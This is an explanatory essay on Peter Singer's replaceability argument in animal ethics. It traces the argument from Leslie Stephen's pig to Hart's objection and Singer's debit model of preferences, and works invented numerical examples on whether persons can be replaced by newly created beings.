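# Singer's debit model of preferences and whether persons are replaceable

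## What does it mean to say that a living being is replaceable?

A being is replaceable if we can morally make up for killing it painlessly by creating another whose life will be at least as good as the rest of the first one's would have been. The idea comes from an old dispute about eating meat. Its best-known statement is in Peter Singer's applied ethics textbook *Practical Ethics* (third edition, 2011; first published around 1980). Singer holds that animals with no sense of their own future are replaceable and that persons are not.

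Many readers recoil from the first half of this view, and the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart challenged the second. He asked why new preferences, created for the purpose and then satisfied, could not outweigh the ones that a killing leaves unfulfilled. Singer replied by comparing preferences to debts. In the preface to the third edition, he admits that the passages on replacement left him more philosophically uncertain than anything else in the book.

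### Stephen's pig

The replaceability argument is older than its name. In 1789 Jeremy Bentham, the founder of utilitarianism, wrote that the animals we eat are "never the worse for being dead". Delon (2016), in *The Replaceability Argument in the Ethics of Animal Husbandry*, reads this passage as an early version of the argument. The standard example comes from the British essayist Leslie Stephen, who wrote in 1896 that the argument from humanity was the weakest of all the arguments for vegetarianism: "The pig has a stronger interest than anyone in the demand for bacon." He added that if everyone were Jewish, there would be no pigs.

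Henry Salt, an early English campaigner for animal rights, quoted more of the passage in order to attack it. *Mr Leslie Stephen as Moralist* (Salt 1896) gives the fuller text, in which the pig gets a good sty and plenty to eat every day in exchange for an early death, and so "makes a good bargain of it". Salt answered that a father could claim the right to kill and eat his children on the same grounds. A bargain also needs someone to make it, and a pig that doesn't yet exist cannot choose a short life over none.

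That reply works against Stephen's bargain, but less well against a second idea, which Salt himself attributed to Stephen a few months later. In *The Philosopher and the Pig* (1896), Salt pictured Stephen at a butcher's window, congratulating himself that he had benefited this pig by eating its predecessor and would soon benefit some unborn pig by eating this one. Salt meant it as a joke, but philosophers now discuss an idea with the same structure. Delon separates the two ideas. In the first, the pig's good life makes up for its own early death. In the second, the death may be a real loss to the pig, but the good of the next pig's life offsets it from the standpoint of the world as a whole.

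The second idea is what Singer (2011) calls the replaceability argument in *Taking Life*, his chapter on killing animals. People who eat meat are responsible for an animal's death, and so for the loss of the pleasure it would have had. They are also responsible for the next animal's existence, since nobody would breed it if nobody wanted the meat. If the next animal's life is as pleasant as the rest of the first one's would have been, the gain makes up for the loss.

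The argument applies to actual meat-eating only under several conditions. The animals must have lives worth living, which rules out modern factory farms, as Singer points out and as two recent defenders of the argument, the food writers Michael Pollan and Hugh Fearnley-Whittingstall, accept. The killing must be painless, and no one else may be made worse off. The successor must be an animal that would not otherwise have existed, so the argument does not apply to catching wild fish. It is doubtful whether farms can meet these conditions, but that is an empirical question, separate from the philosophical question of what follows if they do.

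### Persons and merely conscious beings

Singer's answer depends on what sort of being dies. By a person he means a self-conscious being, of any species or kind, that sees itself as existing over time. He takes this sense from John Locke, who held that a person can consider itself the same thinking thing at different times and places. By this definition, a newborn baby is a member of *Homo sapiens* but not yet a person, and some animals may be persons. When two scientists at the University of Nevada showed a mirror to Washoe, a chimpanzee they had taught to sign, and asked her who it was, she answered "Me, Washoe."

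A merely conscious being feels pleasure and pain but has no conception of its own future. Singer puts many animals in this class, along with newborn infants and some people with intellectual disabilities. Such a being may want a pleasant experience to continue while it lasts, but on his account its desires do not survive sleep. From its own point of view, it wakes as though it were a new being. If only thwarted desires counted, killing it painlessly would be no worse than anaesthetising it.

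Which animals are merely conscious is open to dispute. One respondent to Singer's chapter gave the example of a cow walking to a greener part of the pasture. The cow wants something in the near future, and a painless death on the way would frustrate that want, whether or not the cow has any concept of life and death. If short-range wants like this are enough to make an animal more than merely conscious, many farm animals may fall outside that class. Singer says only that it is hard to name merely conscious animals with confidence, and reasonable to suppose that there are some.

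The other distinction is between two forms of utilitarianism, the family of theories on which the right act is the one with the best overall consequences. Hedonistic utilitarians want the greatest surplus of pleasure over pain, while preference utilitarians want the greatest satisfaction of preferences, counting everyone's equally. Singer was a preference utilitarian in all three editions, and he thinks that preferences explain what is especially wrong with killing a person. But if the pig has no preference about going on living, they can't explain why killing it painlessly would be wrong. To object to that killing, Singer has to say that the pig's future pleasure is good whether or not anyone prefers it, which he concedes goes beyond his preference utilitarian starting point.

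### Whose pleasure counts?

Suppose, then, that the pig's pleasure is good. We can change the amount of pleasure in the world by changing how pleasant existing beings' lives are, or by changing how many beings there are to enjoy life. Utilitarians disagree about whether adding beings with pleasant lives matters in the same way as making existing lives more pleasant.

On what Singer calls the total view, good added by creating new beings counts as much as good added to existing ones. On the prior existence view, only beings who exist, or will exist whatever we choose, count in a decision. The Oxford philosopher Jeff McMahan notes in *Are Animals – and Persons – Morally "Replaceable"?* (2025) that the second label is a little misleading, because it suggests that only those alive now count. On this view, people born next century count too, if our choice does not determine whether they are born.

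An invented case shows the difference. A farmer has room for one pig. Pig A would enjoy 10 more units of pleasure, net of pain, if it lived out its life. The farmer could instead kill A painlessly and breed pig B, which would otherwise never exist and would enjoy 12 units over its whole life. The choice affects no one else.

On the total view, sparing A yields 10 units and replacing it with B yields 12, so replacement is better. If B's life contained exactly 10, the two choices would be equally good. Killing A and leaving the sty empty would yield nothing, so even the total view does not generally permit the farmer to kill pigs. On the prior existence view, B's 12 units do not count because B's existence depends on the decision. Only A's units count, which are 10 if A lives and none if A dies. Killing A is therefore worse by 10, even if B's life would contain 1,000.

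Singer compares sentient beings, on the total view, to receptacles for something valuable. A broken receptacle does not matter so long as its contents can be moved to another without spilling. He warns against taking this image too seriously. Unlike a liquid in a jug, pleasure cannot exist apart from a conscious being, so even on the total view a sentient being is not merely a receptacle. The warning is fair, and it rules out one crude reading of the theory, but it does not protect pig A from being replaced. The farmer's sum counts only how much pleasure there is, so it comes out the same whether pleasure is inside the pig or is a state of the pig.

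The total view also has consequences that few meat eaters would welcome. If creating happy lives is good, it is presumably good to have as many as the planet can hold, and it can hold far more happy small animals than happy humans. Singer observes that a defender of meat eating therefore needs a reason to prefer happy people to happy mice. But anyone with such a reason should want as many happy people as possible, and the earth can feed more people on plants than on meat, except on land fit only for pasture.

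### Why Singer gave up the prior existence view

The prior existence view rules out replacement, and it fits what most people think about having children. Singer imagines a couple for whom the advantages and disadvantages of parenthood balance out, and whose children would probably lead enjoyable lives. On the total view, the children's future pleasure is a significant reason to have them. Singer doubts that many couples would see it that way.

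Singer was once close to the prior existence view. According to Delon, he sided with Salt in *Animal Liberation* (1975) and changed his mind while writing *Practical Ethics*, under the influence of the Oxford philosopher Derek Parfit. For a time he applied the total view to beings that are not self-conscious and the prior existence view to those that are. Persson (1995), in *Peter Singer on Why Persons are Irreplaceable*, notes that the second edition of *Practical Ethics* dropped this compromise.

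One reason for the change was a case in which a couple know that any child they conceive now will inherit a genetic defect, suffer throughout its life and die before its second birthday. Almost everyone thinks it would be wrong to conceive this child. But because the child's existence depends on the couple's choice, its suffering gives them no reason against conceiving it on the prior existence view, just as a happy child's pleasure would give them no reason to conceive. A defender of the view must either accept this or explain why possible misery counts and possible happiness does not. McMahan (2009), in *Asymmetries in the Morality of Causing People to Exist*, describes that uneven treatment as the common opinion and questions whether anyone can justify it. Singer's best defence of the prior existence view is that conceiving the child is not wrong, but that the parents should end its life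 once it exists. He calls this paradoxical at best. Where euthanasia is a crime, the parents may have overriding reasons not to end the child's life, and a child with a less quickly fatal condition might then suffer for decades without anyone having done wrong.

Parfit's case is harder because nobody in it has a miserable life. One woman is three months pregnant, and her fetus has a defect that will make the child's life considerably worse, though still well worth living. She could cure it by taking a pill with no side effects. A second woman is not yet pregnant but has a temporary condition. If she conceives within three months, her child will have the same defect, with no cure; if she waits, her child will not have it. The first woman does not take the pill, and the second does not wait. In Singer's retelling, both have done wrong, and equally so if waiting was no harder than taking the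 pill.

However, only the first woman has harmed her child. If the second woman's child complains, the mother can reply that waiting would have meant a different egg and sperm, and so a different child. The child she had would never have existed, and its life is worth living. On the prior existence view, that reply is a complete defence, because each possible child's existence depends on her choice. To say that she did wrong, we have to compare the child she had with the healthier child she could have had.

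Singer finds the same structure in climate policy, where he adapts another of Parfit's cases. Under Business As Usual, we go on burning the cheapest fuel and live well, as do our children and perhaps our grandchildren, but people some centuries from now have much worse lives that are still worth living. Under Sustainability, the next few generations give up a little and later ones are much better off. The two policies also lead people to travel, work and settle in different places, so different couples meet and have different children. The people of the twenty-third century under Business As Usual would not have been better off under Sustainability, because they would never have been born. On the prior existence view, nothing then counts against our own convenience, yet Singer takes it as plain that choosing Business As Usual would be wrong. Salt had told his opponents never to argue "as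 if from the abyss of the non-existent", and Singer now asks why they should not.

Singer concludes that the lives of people who might exist bear on what we should do, and that this brings us a step closer to accepting replacement. McMahan objects that the second woman's choice differs from replacement. One child is born whatever she decides, so she faces what Parfit called a same-number choice, in which the outcomes differ in who exists but not in how many. Replacement changes the number, since only one pig ever lives if the farmer spares pig A, but two do if he replaces it.

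McMahan uses lifespans to show why this matters. Parfit thought that we have as much reason to create a person who will live to 80, instead of a different person who would live to 60, as to save a 60-year-old who will then live to 80. Twenty years of good life are at stake in each case, and some people may agree with him. But it is hard to believe that we have as much reason to create an additional person who will live to 60 as to save a 20-year-old who will then live to 80, even though sixty years are at stake in each case. Parfit never claimed that these two reasons are equally strong. Nor did he infer, from his view of same-number choices, that there is a reason to create a happy person rather than nobody.

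The objection seems right, but its scope is limited. It does not weaken the case against the prior existence view, which McMahan agrees is unacceptable, though some philosophers still defend versions of it. The objection applies most clearly to the case of the two women. It also applies to the climate case if both policies lead to equally large populations, which Singer does not specify. But it does not apply to the case of the miserable child, where the choice is between one more being and none. Singer can still argue for replaceability from that case, because if it is bad to create a miserable being, it is hard to explain why it is not good to create a happy one. This difficulty does not prove that no explanation exists. Even someone who accepts that creating a happy being is good must also assume, to justify slaughtering pig A, that the good of creating B is as weighty as the good of letting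 A live. McMahan accepts that there is a reason to create well-off individuals, but thinks it is weaker than the reason to give the same benefit to someone who already has an interest in it.

### Humans at a similar mental level

The argument does not depend on species. If it holds for pigs that have no conception of their future, it also holds for humans at a similar mental level, and Singer invents a case to make the reader feel this. In his case, parents may order a clone of each newborn child to serve as an organ donor. The clones grow in artificial wombs and are genetically modified so that their minds never develop beyond an infant's. Their keepers rear them apart from other people so that the parents do not become too attached to them to use their organs. The clones live like happy, well-tended babies until a doctor kills them humanely, and sales of their organs fund the next generation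 of clones. Some Buddhists object and recommend that the clones live out their natural lifespan. A modern Leslie Stephen could reply that the clones have a stronger interest than anyone in the demand for organs, since they would not exist in a Buddhist world.

Most people who are content with Stephen's version will dislike this one. Singer argues that they cannot accept the first and reject the second unless they favour humans simply for being human, which he regards as a prejudice of the same type as racism. The case does not show that replacement is wrong, and a reader could accept both practices or neither. But it makes the argument harder to accept for anyone who wanted it only to defend eating bacon. According to McMahan, Singer became a target of public abuse because he later extended replaceability to human fetuses and newborn infants, not because of his original claim about animals.

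The clones are easier to replace than an ordinary baby. A healthy newborn has most of a human lifetime ahead of it, and a successor would have to match all of that, whereas a clone has only more infancy ahead. The genetic modification also matters because, without it, the clones would grow up, learn that their organs were to be taken and want to keep them. Singer thinks that no successor, however happy, could then make up for killing one.

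## Why does Singer think that killing a person is different?

A clone with a normal mind would want to keep its heart, and it would want things for next year that it could have only by keeping it. Singer's case against killing persons rests on wants of this kind. He makes it as a preference utilitarian, and it has four premises:

1. Acting against a being's preference is wrong unless other preferences outweigh it.
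2. Persons have preferences about their own future, many of them central to their lives.
3. Killing a person thwarts all of these preferences at once.
4. A merely conscious being has no preferences about its future for a killing to thwart.

It follows that killing a person is wrong in a way that painlessly killing a merely conscious being is not. Singer's examples of preferences about the future are wanting to complete one's studies, to have children and to go on living.

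A preference can be thwarted, in this sense, without anyone feeling frustrated. If a woman goes to bed intending to finish her degree and dies in her sleep, she never learns that she won't finish it. A hedonistic utilitarian can count the pleasure she would have had, but not any disappointment, because she feels none. A preference utilitarian counts the fact that she doesn't get what she wanted.

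People sometimes want things that they would not want on reflection. R. G. Frey, a philosopher with utilitarian sympathies, raised this in a 2011 online discussion of Singer's chapter, asking whether the theory counts the desires we actually have, the ones we will have later, or the ones we would have if we were fully informed. Singer replied that it counts those we would have if we were fully informed and thinking calmly. Someone who spends one terrible evening wanting to die may therefore still prefer, in the relevant sense, to go on living. Singer accepts the drawback that what the theory treats as good for a person may differ from what that person thinks is good.

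### How much does a thwarted preference count?

The argument is supposed to give preference utilitarians an advantage over hedonistic ones. Killing a person and killing a pig both destroy future pleasure. Hedonistic utilitarians usually explain why killing people is generally worse by pointing to the effects on others: the victim's family is unhappy, and other people fear that they will be next. Singer later gave this explanation himself in a 2014 book with Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek, which *What's the Point of Self-consciousness?* (Zuolo 2016) quotes. The explanation is weak if the killing stays secret and nobody misses the victim.

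On the argument from preferences, killing a person is wrong because of what happens to the person who dies. This fits a common assumption, which McMahan adopts in *Preferences, Death, and the Ethics of Killing*, that in most cases where killing is wrong, how wrong it is depends on how bad death is for the victim.

The philosopher Suzanne Uniacke doubts that the advantage is as large as it looks. In the abstract of a 2002 article, she calls the preference utilitarian case against killing people "overstated and overrated". Her criticism covers the claim that a person's preferences are non-replaceable. In a passage that Zuolo quotes, she considers preferences that would have gone unsatisfied anyway. If killing is bad because it prevents the victim from getting what she wants, then a preference counts against killing the victim only if she would otherwise have satisfied it, no matter how strongly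 she holds it.

A composer might most want to write a great opera, which she would never manage, and also mildly look forward to the spring. Killing her in January would deprive her of the spring but not of the opera. On Uniacke's reasoning, her death would even prevent something bad, because she would not live to see her main ambition fail. It would then be worse to kill someone with modest desires that she can satisfy than someone with passionate ones that she can't.

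A preference utilitarian could best reply to Uniacke by appealing to the composer's desire to go on living. Unless she was about to die anyway, she would have satisfied that desire, at least for a time, if nobody had killed her. A preference utilitarian could also say that killing her thwarts her ambition, whatever would have happened otherwise, but it is hard to see how the killing makes things worse with respect to a desire that would have gone unsatisfied anyway. Uniacke's point therefore leaves Singer with an objection to killing most people, but it shows that he can't measure how bad a killing is by adding up everything the victim hoped for.

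### Death and sleep

Singer also needs to show that a merely conscious being has nothing comparable to lose, and for this he relies on his claim that its desires do not survive sleep. Suppose someone painlessly kills a farmer's merely conscious animals while they sleep and replaces them with the same number of new animals that would not otherwise have existed. Singer argues that, from the perspective of the animals' awareness, this is no different from an ordinary night. On his view, death ends their experiences much as birth begins them, so a birth can cancel out a death.

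Singer supports the comparison with a test of universalizability, which asks us to put ourselves in the place of everyone an act affects. If I imagine being a person, I find desires that last through the night, such as the desire to have children, whereas if I imagine being merely conscious, I find only desires for something now, such as getting out of pain. Singer concludes that I would lose more by dying than by temporarily losing consciousness only if I were a person.

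The conclusion follows if a being can lose only what it already wants. David Sztybel, another participant in the online discussion, rejected that assumption. He distinguished between what an animal is interested in and what is in its interests. A vet who gives a dog an anaesthetic does it for the dog's sake, even though the dog neither expects nor understands it. Sztybel argued that a long series of happy moments is likewise good for an animal, even if it never remembers or anticipates any of them, and that death ends this series instead of just interrupting it as sleep does.

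Singer answered that an animal in pain prefers to escape that pain now, which is reason enough for the anaesthetic. He added that he was not denying that dogs have preferences about the future, but he was not sure that beings without such preferences have any interest in continued life. If they do, he could not see how that interest differs from the interest a merely possible being has in coming into existence.

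That last comparison seems too strong. An animal asleep in a barn already exists, so it can miss out on tomorrow in a way that a merely possible animal can't. Singer could say that tomorrow's pleasure belongs to the sleeping animal only in a weak sense, because nothing in its mind connects the two days. Sztybel thinks the continued existence of the same mind is enough to connect them. The comparison with sleep won't persuade anyone who agrees with him, because it is based only on what the animals are aware of.

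### From two classes to degrees

The cow that dies on its way to greener grass is an example from Lori Gruen, a philosopher who works on animal ethics. She argued more generally that any interest that takes time to satisfy brings with it an interest in staying alive that long. Chickens, for example, gather material for a nest and pick a spot to build it. A puppy or a human infant has an interest in being cuddled, and so a derivative interest in continuing to exist. Gruen accepted that thwarting such interests may be less wrong than thwarting those of persons.

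It is unclear whether every desire works this way. McMahan uses the philosopher Bernard Williams's distinction between conditional desires, whose satisfaction matters only if one is going to stay alive, and categorical desires, which give one a reason to stay alive. Thirst is usually conditional. We want water because we expect to be alive and thirsty, and few of us stay alive in order to drink it. If the cow's desire for better grass is like this, then killing the cow removes the point of satisfying the desire, and it is doubtful that the cow loses anything by not reaching the grass. But some animal desires may be less like thirst, such as those of a chicken that has spent the morning on a nest.

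Singer did not use this defence. He agreed with Gruen that there is no clear-cut line and cited studies of scrub jays that appear to show birds anticipating the future. He said that between the second and third editions he had come to accept that this ability comes in degrees. On his revised view, painlessly killing an animal that anticipates the future in the way Gruen describes is wrong, but less seriously wrong than killing a being with a clearer and longer view of its own future.

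Singer had already changed his position once. His tentative early compromise, in the first edition of *Practical Ethics* (1979), kept the prior existence view only for persons. It made persons irreplaceable through a rule about whose good counts.

In the second edition (1993), Singer applied one theory to all sentient beings. In its preface, quoted in *Peter Singer on Why Persons are Irreplaceable*, he explains that preference utilitarianism by itself draws "a sufficiently sharp distinction" between persons and other sentient beings. Persons would be irreplaceable because of what they want, without a special rule. Zuolo regards this edition as Singer's most coherent attempt to argue from preferences.

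In the preface to the third edition, Singer writes that he can no longer maintain with any confidence that an answer based solely on preference utilitarianism is satisfactory. After reading a draft of Parfit's *On What Matters*, he had also become more willing to consider that some ethical truths do not depend on what anyone desires. In the 2014 book, he and de Lazari-Radek defended hedonistic utilitarianism, according to which the difference between beings with and without self-awareness is "not intrinsically significant".

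The move to degrees is compatible with the argument from thwarted preferences, since the number and strength of such preferences can vary. But it makes the sharp distinction of 1993 hard to keep. Suppose a hen's only plan is for this afternoon. If one thwarted preference is enough to make a being irreplaceable, then the hen is irreplaceable, and so are many of the animals people eat. If one is not enough, Singer needs to say what is, and a difference of degree has no obvious cutoff.

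### When millions want you dead

The argument's opening premise makes an exception for cases where other preferences outweigh the victim's, so Singer is not claiming that persons have a right to life that holds whatever the consequences. Frey's main objection is that this exception is too generous. He imagines that millions of people come to desire your death intensely, and may even want you to suffer extreme torment first and build camps to make sure of it. Your desire to live is strong, but it is one desire against millions. If all these desires count, the theory seems to provide a reason to kill you, and Frey asks what principle would justify ignoring or discounting those of the millions.

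Singer holds that at the most fundamental level every desire counts, "horrible as it may sound", including those of the sadist and the rapist. But victims suffer far more from torture than sadists would from going without it, so we are right to make torture a crime and encourage repugnance at it. Once we have set up such a system, we give sadistic desires no weight in everyday decisions.

This is a reasonable account of why a utilitarian society would have laws against torture, but it is a weaker answer to Frey. Singer compares how much each side suffers, and the victim of a painless killing does not suffer at all. He also says nothing about numbers, and Frey's example depends on them. If enough people hated you strongly enough, their preferences could still outweigh yours at the fundamental level, even if a wise society would tell its members never to make that calculation. Zuolo raises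 a version of the problem that needs only two individuals, arguing that Singer cannot rule out in theory that one self-conscious being has stronger preferences that only killing another would satisfy.

These cases don't involve replacement, because the people who want you dead already exist, and so do their desires. Likewise, if a surgeon kills one patient to use his organs to save five others, the five already exist rather than being created to replace him. A utilitarian may have to approve of the killing, and many people regard that as a reason to reject utilitarianism. But a theory could accept killings of this kind and still hold that persons are irreplaceable.

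### Hart's objection

H. L. A. Hart raised an objection about replacement in a review of the first edition, and Singer quotes it in the third. Hart points out that preference utilitarianism, like hedonistic utilitarianism, is a maximizing theory. Singer already accepts that the preferences of others may outweigh any of a person's preferences, including the desire to live. Hart then asks, "why cannot they be outweighed by new preferences created to take their place?" If they can be, self-conscious beings are replaceable in the same way as other beings, whichever type of utilitarianism one holds.

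It is hard to avoid this conclusion by giving more weight to thwarted preferences, as an invented case shows. Ada has preferences about her future with a combined strength of 100, and she will satisfy them all if she lives. Someone could instead kill her, painlessly and in secret, and create Ben, who would otherwise never exist and who would also satisfy all his preferences. This example assumes for now that satisfying a preference is a gain in proportion to its strength, whether or not someone created the preference in order to satisfy it.

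Sparing Ada adds 100 to the total. If a thwarted preference adds nothing, replacing her is better whenever Ben's preferences add up to more than 100. That seems to make replacement too easy to justify, since Ada's thwarted preferences should still count. If thwarting a preference instead subtracts as much as satisfying it would have added, replacement yields Ben's total minus 100, so it is better only if his total is more than 200.

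A defender of Ada could keep raising the weight of thwarted preferences. If each unit of thwarted preference counts as a loss of *k* units, replacing her is better when Ben's total is greater than 100 × (1 + *k*). With *k* at 9, Ben's total must be more than 1,000. A larger *k* protects Ada against more potential successors, but for any finite *k* there is some total that would justify killing her, and several successors together might reach it if one can't.

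The theory would even require the killing if Ben's total were high enough, because a maximizing theory requires us to choose the best available outcome. Frey notes that if an animal's successor would have a better life, we might seem to be morally required to kill the animal, and that the same argument applies to humans unless something sets them apart.

Hart's objection also reaches further than Frey's. Only a limited number of people, usually none, already want Ada dead. But the killer can create people whose desires outweigh Ada's, limited only by the resources needed to create and satisfy those desires.

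Counting preferences instead of pleasure does not help, because the theory still adds them up. McMahan similarly argues that whether a form of utilitarianism makes persons replaceable depends on whether it recognises reasons to create good by creating individuals, not on whether that good is pleasure or satisfied preferences. On the prior existence view, Ben's preferences would not count.

Singer's compromise in the first edition would have protected Ada in this way. But McMahan, like Singer, thinks preference utilitarians cannot plausibly restrict their theory in this way, because of cases such as the miserable child's.

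After giving up the compromise, Singer needed another reason why satisfying Ben's preferences cannot make up for thwarting Ada's. He rejected the assumption that satisfying a preference is a gain even if someone created the preference in order to satisfy it. Instead, he argued that creating a preference opens a debit, which satisfying the preference only cancels. He relied on the same model in 2011, when Leslie Francis and Mark Bernstein asked him versions of Hart's question.

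## How does Singer's ledger of preferences work?

Singer accepts Hart's premise that preference utilitarianism is a maximizing theory, but denies that it implies that we should create new preferences in order to satisfy them. If someone already wants something, it is good that they get it. Singer calls creating a new want and then satisfying it a package deal, which he thinks we have to judge as a whole.

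Singer judges whether it is good to satisfy or create a preference by imagining himself in the other person's place. If I imagine having an unsatisfied preference, I would like it satisfied, because that is what having an unsatisfied preference means. It is less obvious whether I would like someone to give me a new preference that I could then satisfy. Singer says it depends on the preference.

### Thirst, a walk and an aphrodisiac

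People who expect a good dinner may take a walk first to work up an appetite. People also take supposed aphrodisiacs when they expect a chance to satisfy their sexual desire. In both cases they create a desire on purpose and are glad to have it. But people don't make themselves thirsty just because there is plenty of water in the house.

Singer explains the difference between hunger and thirst by what each leads to. Hunger before a good dinner is a means to more pleasure, which most people already want. Thirst is more like a privation, and quenching it only ends the privation. He infers that creating and satisfying a preference is "in itself neither good nor bad". Whether we welcome it depends on how well the whole experience fits the preferences we already have.

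Suppose, using invented numbers, that a diner has a standing desire for pleasure with a weight of 10. If he sits down without an appetite, dinner satisfies 60 per cent of that desire and leaves 4 units unsatisfied. If he takes the walk first, he acquires a hunger with a weight of 5. Dinner then removes the hunger completely and satisfies 80 per cent of his desire for pleasure, leaving 2 units unsatisfied. The walk has improved things by 2 units. On Singer's account, all of that improvement comes from the standing desire, and the hunger adds nothing.

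In the thirst example, Singer says that he would refuse the thirst even if he could quench it, but if the package of thirst and quenching were simply neutral, he should be indifferent to it. The most likely explanation is that thirst is unpleasant while it lasts and he already prefers not to be uncomfortable. His refusal is then compatible with his conclusion but doesn't establish it. To test whether the package is neutral in itself, we need a case that involves little pleasure or discomfort.

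A footnote in Zinke's *Two Ways to Satisfy (and No Way to Satisfy Utilitarians)* gives an example of Parfit's. Parfit offers to improve your life by injecting you with an addictive drug. You will wake every morning with an extremely strong desire for another injection, which you can satisfy at once because he will give you ample supplies. If every satisfied preference were a gain in proportion to its strength, this would be a generous offer, yet few people would accept it. That supports Singer, at least for cravings, but it doesn't settle whether the same holds for ambition or love.

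Fehige (1998), in *A Pareto Principle for Possible People*, defends the same idea as a general doctrine he calls antifrustrationism. He argues that, other things being equal, having a satisfied preference and not having that preference are equally good.

### From the picture to a formula

Singer presents the ledger, in which satisfying a preference only cancels a debit, as a way of thinking that fits his conclusion about the package. He gives no formula, and Leslie Francis complained in the online discussion of his chapter that he had not explained how the debits work. The simplest formula that matches his description is:

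Ledger entry = −Σ *w*ᵢ(1 − *s*ᵢ)

Here *w*ᵢ is the weight of a person's *i*th preference and *s*ᵢ is the share of it that she satisfies, from 0 for none to 1 for all. We multiply each preference's weight by the share left unsatisfied, add up the results and put a minus sign in front. The best possible entry is zero. A life in which every preference is satisfied has that entry, and so does a stone, because it has no preferences. McMahan points out that if only preferences mattered, this model would allow for ill-being and a neutral state, but not well-being.

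The opposing view, which we can call the credit view, treats a satisfied preference as a positive good even if someone created it in order to satisfy it:

Credit total = Σ *w*ᵢ*s*ᵢ − Σ *w*ᵢ(1 − *s*ᵢ)

This is the satisfied weight minus the frustrated weight.

Suppose that Ana's preferences have a total weight of 100 and, for simplicity, that she will form no new ones. If she lives, 90 of that weight will be satisfied. If someone kills her now, only 20 will be, including preferences she has already satisfied and ones that will be satisfied without her, such as her son's finishing school. Ben, who will exist only if Ana dies, would have preferences with a total weight of 200, of which 190 would be satisfied.

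| Outcome | Satisfied weight | Unsatisfied weight | Ledger | Credit view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana lives | 90 | 10 | −10 | +80 |
| Ana dies and nobody replaces her | 20 | 80 | −80 | −60 |
| Ana dies and Ben replaces her | 210 | 90 | −90 | +120 |

On the credit view, Ben's life is worth +180, which outweighs the −60 left by Ana's death, so replacing her is better than sparing her. On the ledger, Ben contributes −10, because his 190 units of satisfied preference only cancel debits that his own creation opened. They do not reduce Ana's debit of 80.

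If *W* is the total weight of everyone's preferences, the satisfied weight is *W* minus the unsatisfied weight, so the credit total equals *W* plus twice the ledger entry. For Ana alive, that is 100 − 20, or 80. As long as *W* stays the same, the two views rank outcomes in the same order, which is why killing Ana without replacing her is worse on both. They can disagree only when a choice changes *W*, as creating Ben does by raising it from 100 to 300. Supporters of the two views can therefore agree about how to treat people with the preferences they already have. They disagree about whether to count the added 200, which is what Hart's question is about.

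### Weights and waiting

In these sums, we assume that Ana's 100 and Ben's 200 are on the same scale. We can give one person's weights some meaning by asking which preferences she would give up to satisfy her other preferences, but no such test compares her preferences with someone else's. Even for someone who sides with preference utilitarianism, the open questions listed in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Hedonistic vs. Preference Utilitarianism* include how to weigh different agents and how to compare the strength of their preferences.

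Some philosophers and economists think the problem has no solution. If preferences only rank outcomes, without amounts, as ordinalists hold, it is hard to see what Ben's "200" could mean on Ana's scale. Ordinalists have tried to derive comparisons between people from "extended preferences", such as a preference for one person's life in one situation over another person's life in another. In an essay for Fehige and Wessels's collection *Preferences* (1998), the philosopher John Broome argues that this attempt fails and that ordinalism is incompatible with comparing people's good.

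This difficulty affects the credit view more than the ledger in cases like Ana's. Suppose the scale exaggerates Ben's preferences tenfold, so that his satisfied weight is really 19 and his unsatisfied weight 1. On the credit view, replacing Ana now comes to −42, against +80 for sparing her, so the view now favors sparing her. On the ledger, replacing her comes to −81, still far worse than −10. No rescaling of Ben's preferences can change that, because he can add to the debits but never reduce them. The ledger does need a common scale when existing people's preferences conflict, as when a surgeon could kill one patient to save five.

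A second question is whether a debit counts while it is open or only if it is still open at the end. Two hikers each have a thirst with a weight of 5. One drinks after a minute and the other after a day. If only the final balance matters, both have an entry of zero. If we charge 5 for every hour that the thirst lasts, the first hiker's entry is about −0.08 and the second's is −120.

The blog post *empty universe* (2011) restates Singer's model with an example in which someone uses devious means to give you an intense desire for marshmallows. According to the post, making you want them is bad, but the person can cancel this by feeding you marshmallows. That leaves open whether the cancelling makes up for the time you spent wanting them.

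Singer seems to need the ledger to count only the final balance. He says that creating a child whose preferences will all be satisfied is ethically neutral, and it would not be neutral if the time the child spent waiting for each preference to be satisfied also counted as a debit. This implies that waiting doesn't matter in itself. Singer could still say that the second hiker is worse off, because she wanted both to have water and to avoid spending the day thirsty, and a drink in the evening can't satisfy the second preference.

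### Does a debit outlast death?

Suppose that debits lapse when the person who has them dies. If someone kills Ana, her 80 units of unsatisfied preference disappear from the sum. If she lives, her remaining 10 disappear when she eventually dies. The final balance is zero either way, so killing her makes no difference. If debits also count while they are open, killing her is an improvement, because it closes them sooner. In both cases, Singer's explanation of why it is wrong to kill persons would fail, whether or not anyone replaced the victim.

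Debits must therefore remain after death. Singer bases this on the starting premise of his case against killing, that it is wrong to act against a preference that nothing outweighs. Ana wants to go on living when the killer acts, and the killing goes against that preference. So Singer told Francis that killing a being thwarts its future-directed preferences, and that creating another being does not by itself balance the resulting debit.

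The usual definition of satisfaction supports Singer. According to Zinke, a preference is satisfied if and only if what it is a preference for is the case. Ana's preference that her son finish school is therefore satisfied if he finishes after her death, while her preference to be alive next spring is unsatisfied if she dies before then. Her death leaves this second preference unsatisfied, so it would be odd if it also cancelled the debit. Someone who thinks that nothing can be good or bad for a person after she dies will resist this, and may ask whose debit it is when Ana no longer exists. A defender can answer that it belongs to the living Ana, who had the preference.

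It doesn't follow that every debit should outlast death. If Ana is thirsty when she dies, it seems strange to leave her thirst in the ledger forever. Williams distinguishes conditional desires, such as thirst, from categorical desires, which give a person a reason to stay alive. The debits of conditional desires could lapse at death, while those of categorical desires would remain. Singer would then also not have to say that a merely conscious pig leaves a permanent debit if the farmer kills it before feeding it, but none if he kills it afterwards.

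### When the desire goes first

People also lose desires while they are still alive. McMahan notes in passing that, on the debit view, a frustrated desire would be a permanent privation unless the privation ends when the person stops having the desire. Singer doesn't say whether it does, and either answer raises a problem for his view.

If a debit lapses whenever the desire disappears, it can be cleared by either satisfying the desire or removing it. Zinke describes a teenager who longs to be a pop star but sings terribly. Lessons won't help, so her parents do better to interest her in painting or sport until she forgets about singing. That seems harmless, and even kind. But Zinke also imagines a machine that deletes all of a person's unsatisfied preferences and then creates the strongest possible preferences for whatever is already the case. Both steps raise the total on the credit view,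 but if debits lapse, the first step is enough to bring everyone to zero and the second adds nothing.

Under the same rule, a killer could first remove Ana's desire to live, along with her plans, and then kill her without leaving a debit. One might reply that the killer violates Ana's preference that nobody tamper with her desires. Zinke considers a reply of this kind and answers that the killer could remove that preference first, and then the desires themselves.

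If debits never lapse, this method fails, because the desire to live that Ana once had remains unsatisfied. But then a contented accountant who wanted to be an astronaut at six would still carry a debit for that wish, and it is hard to believe that this makes his life worse.

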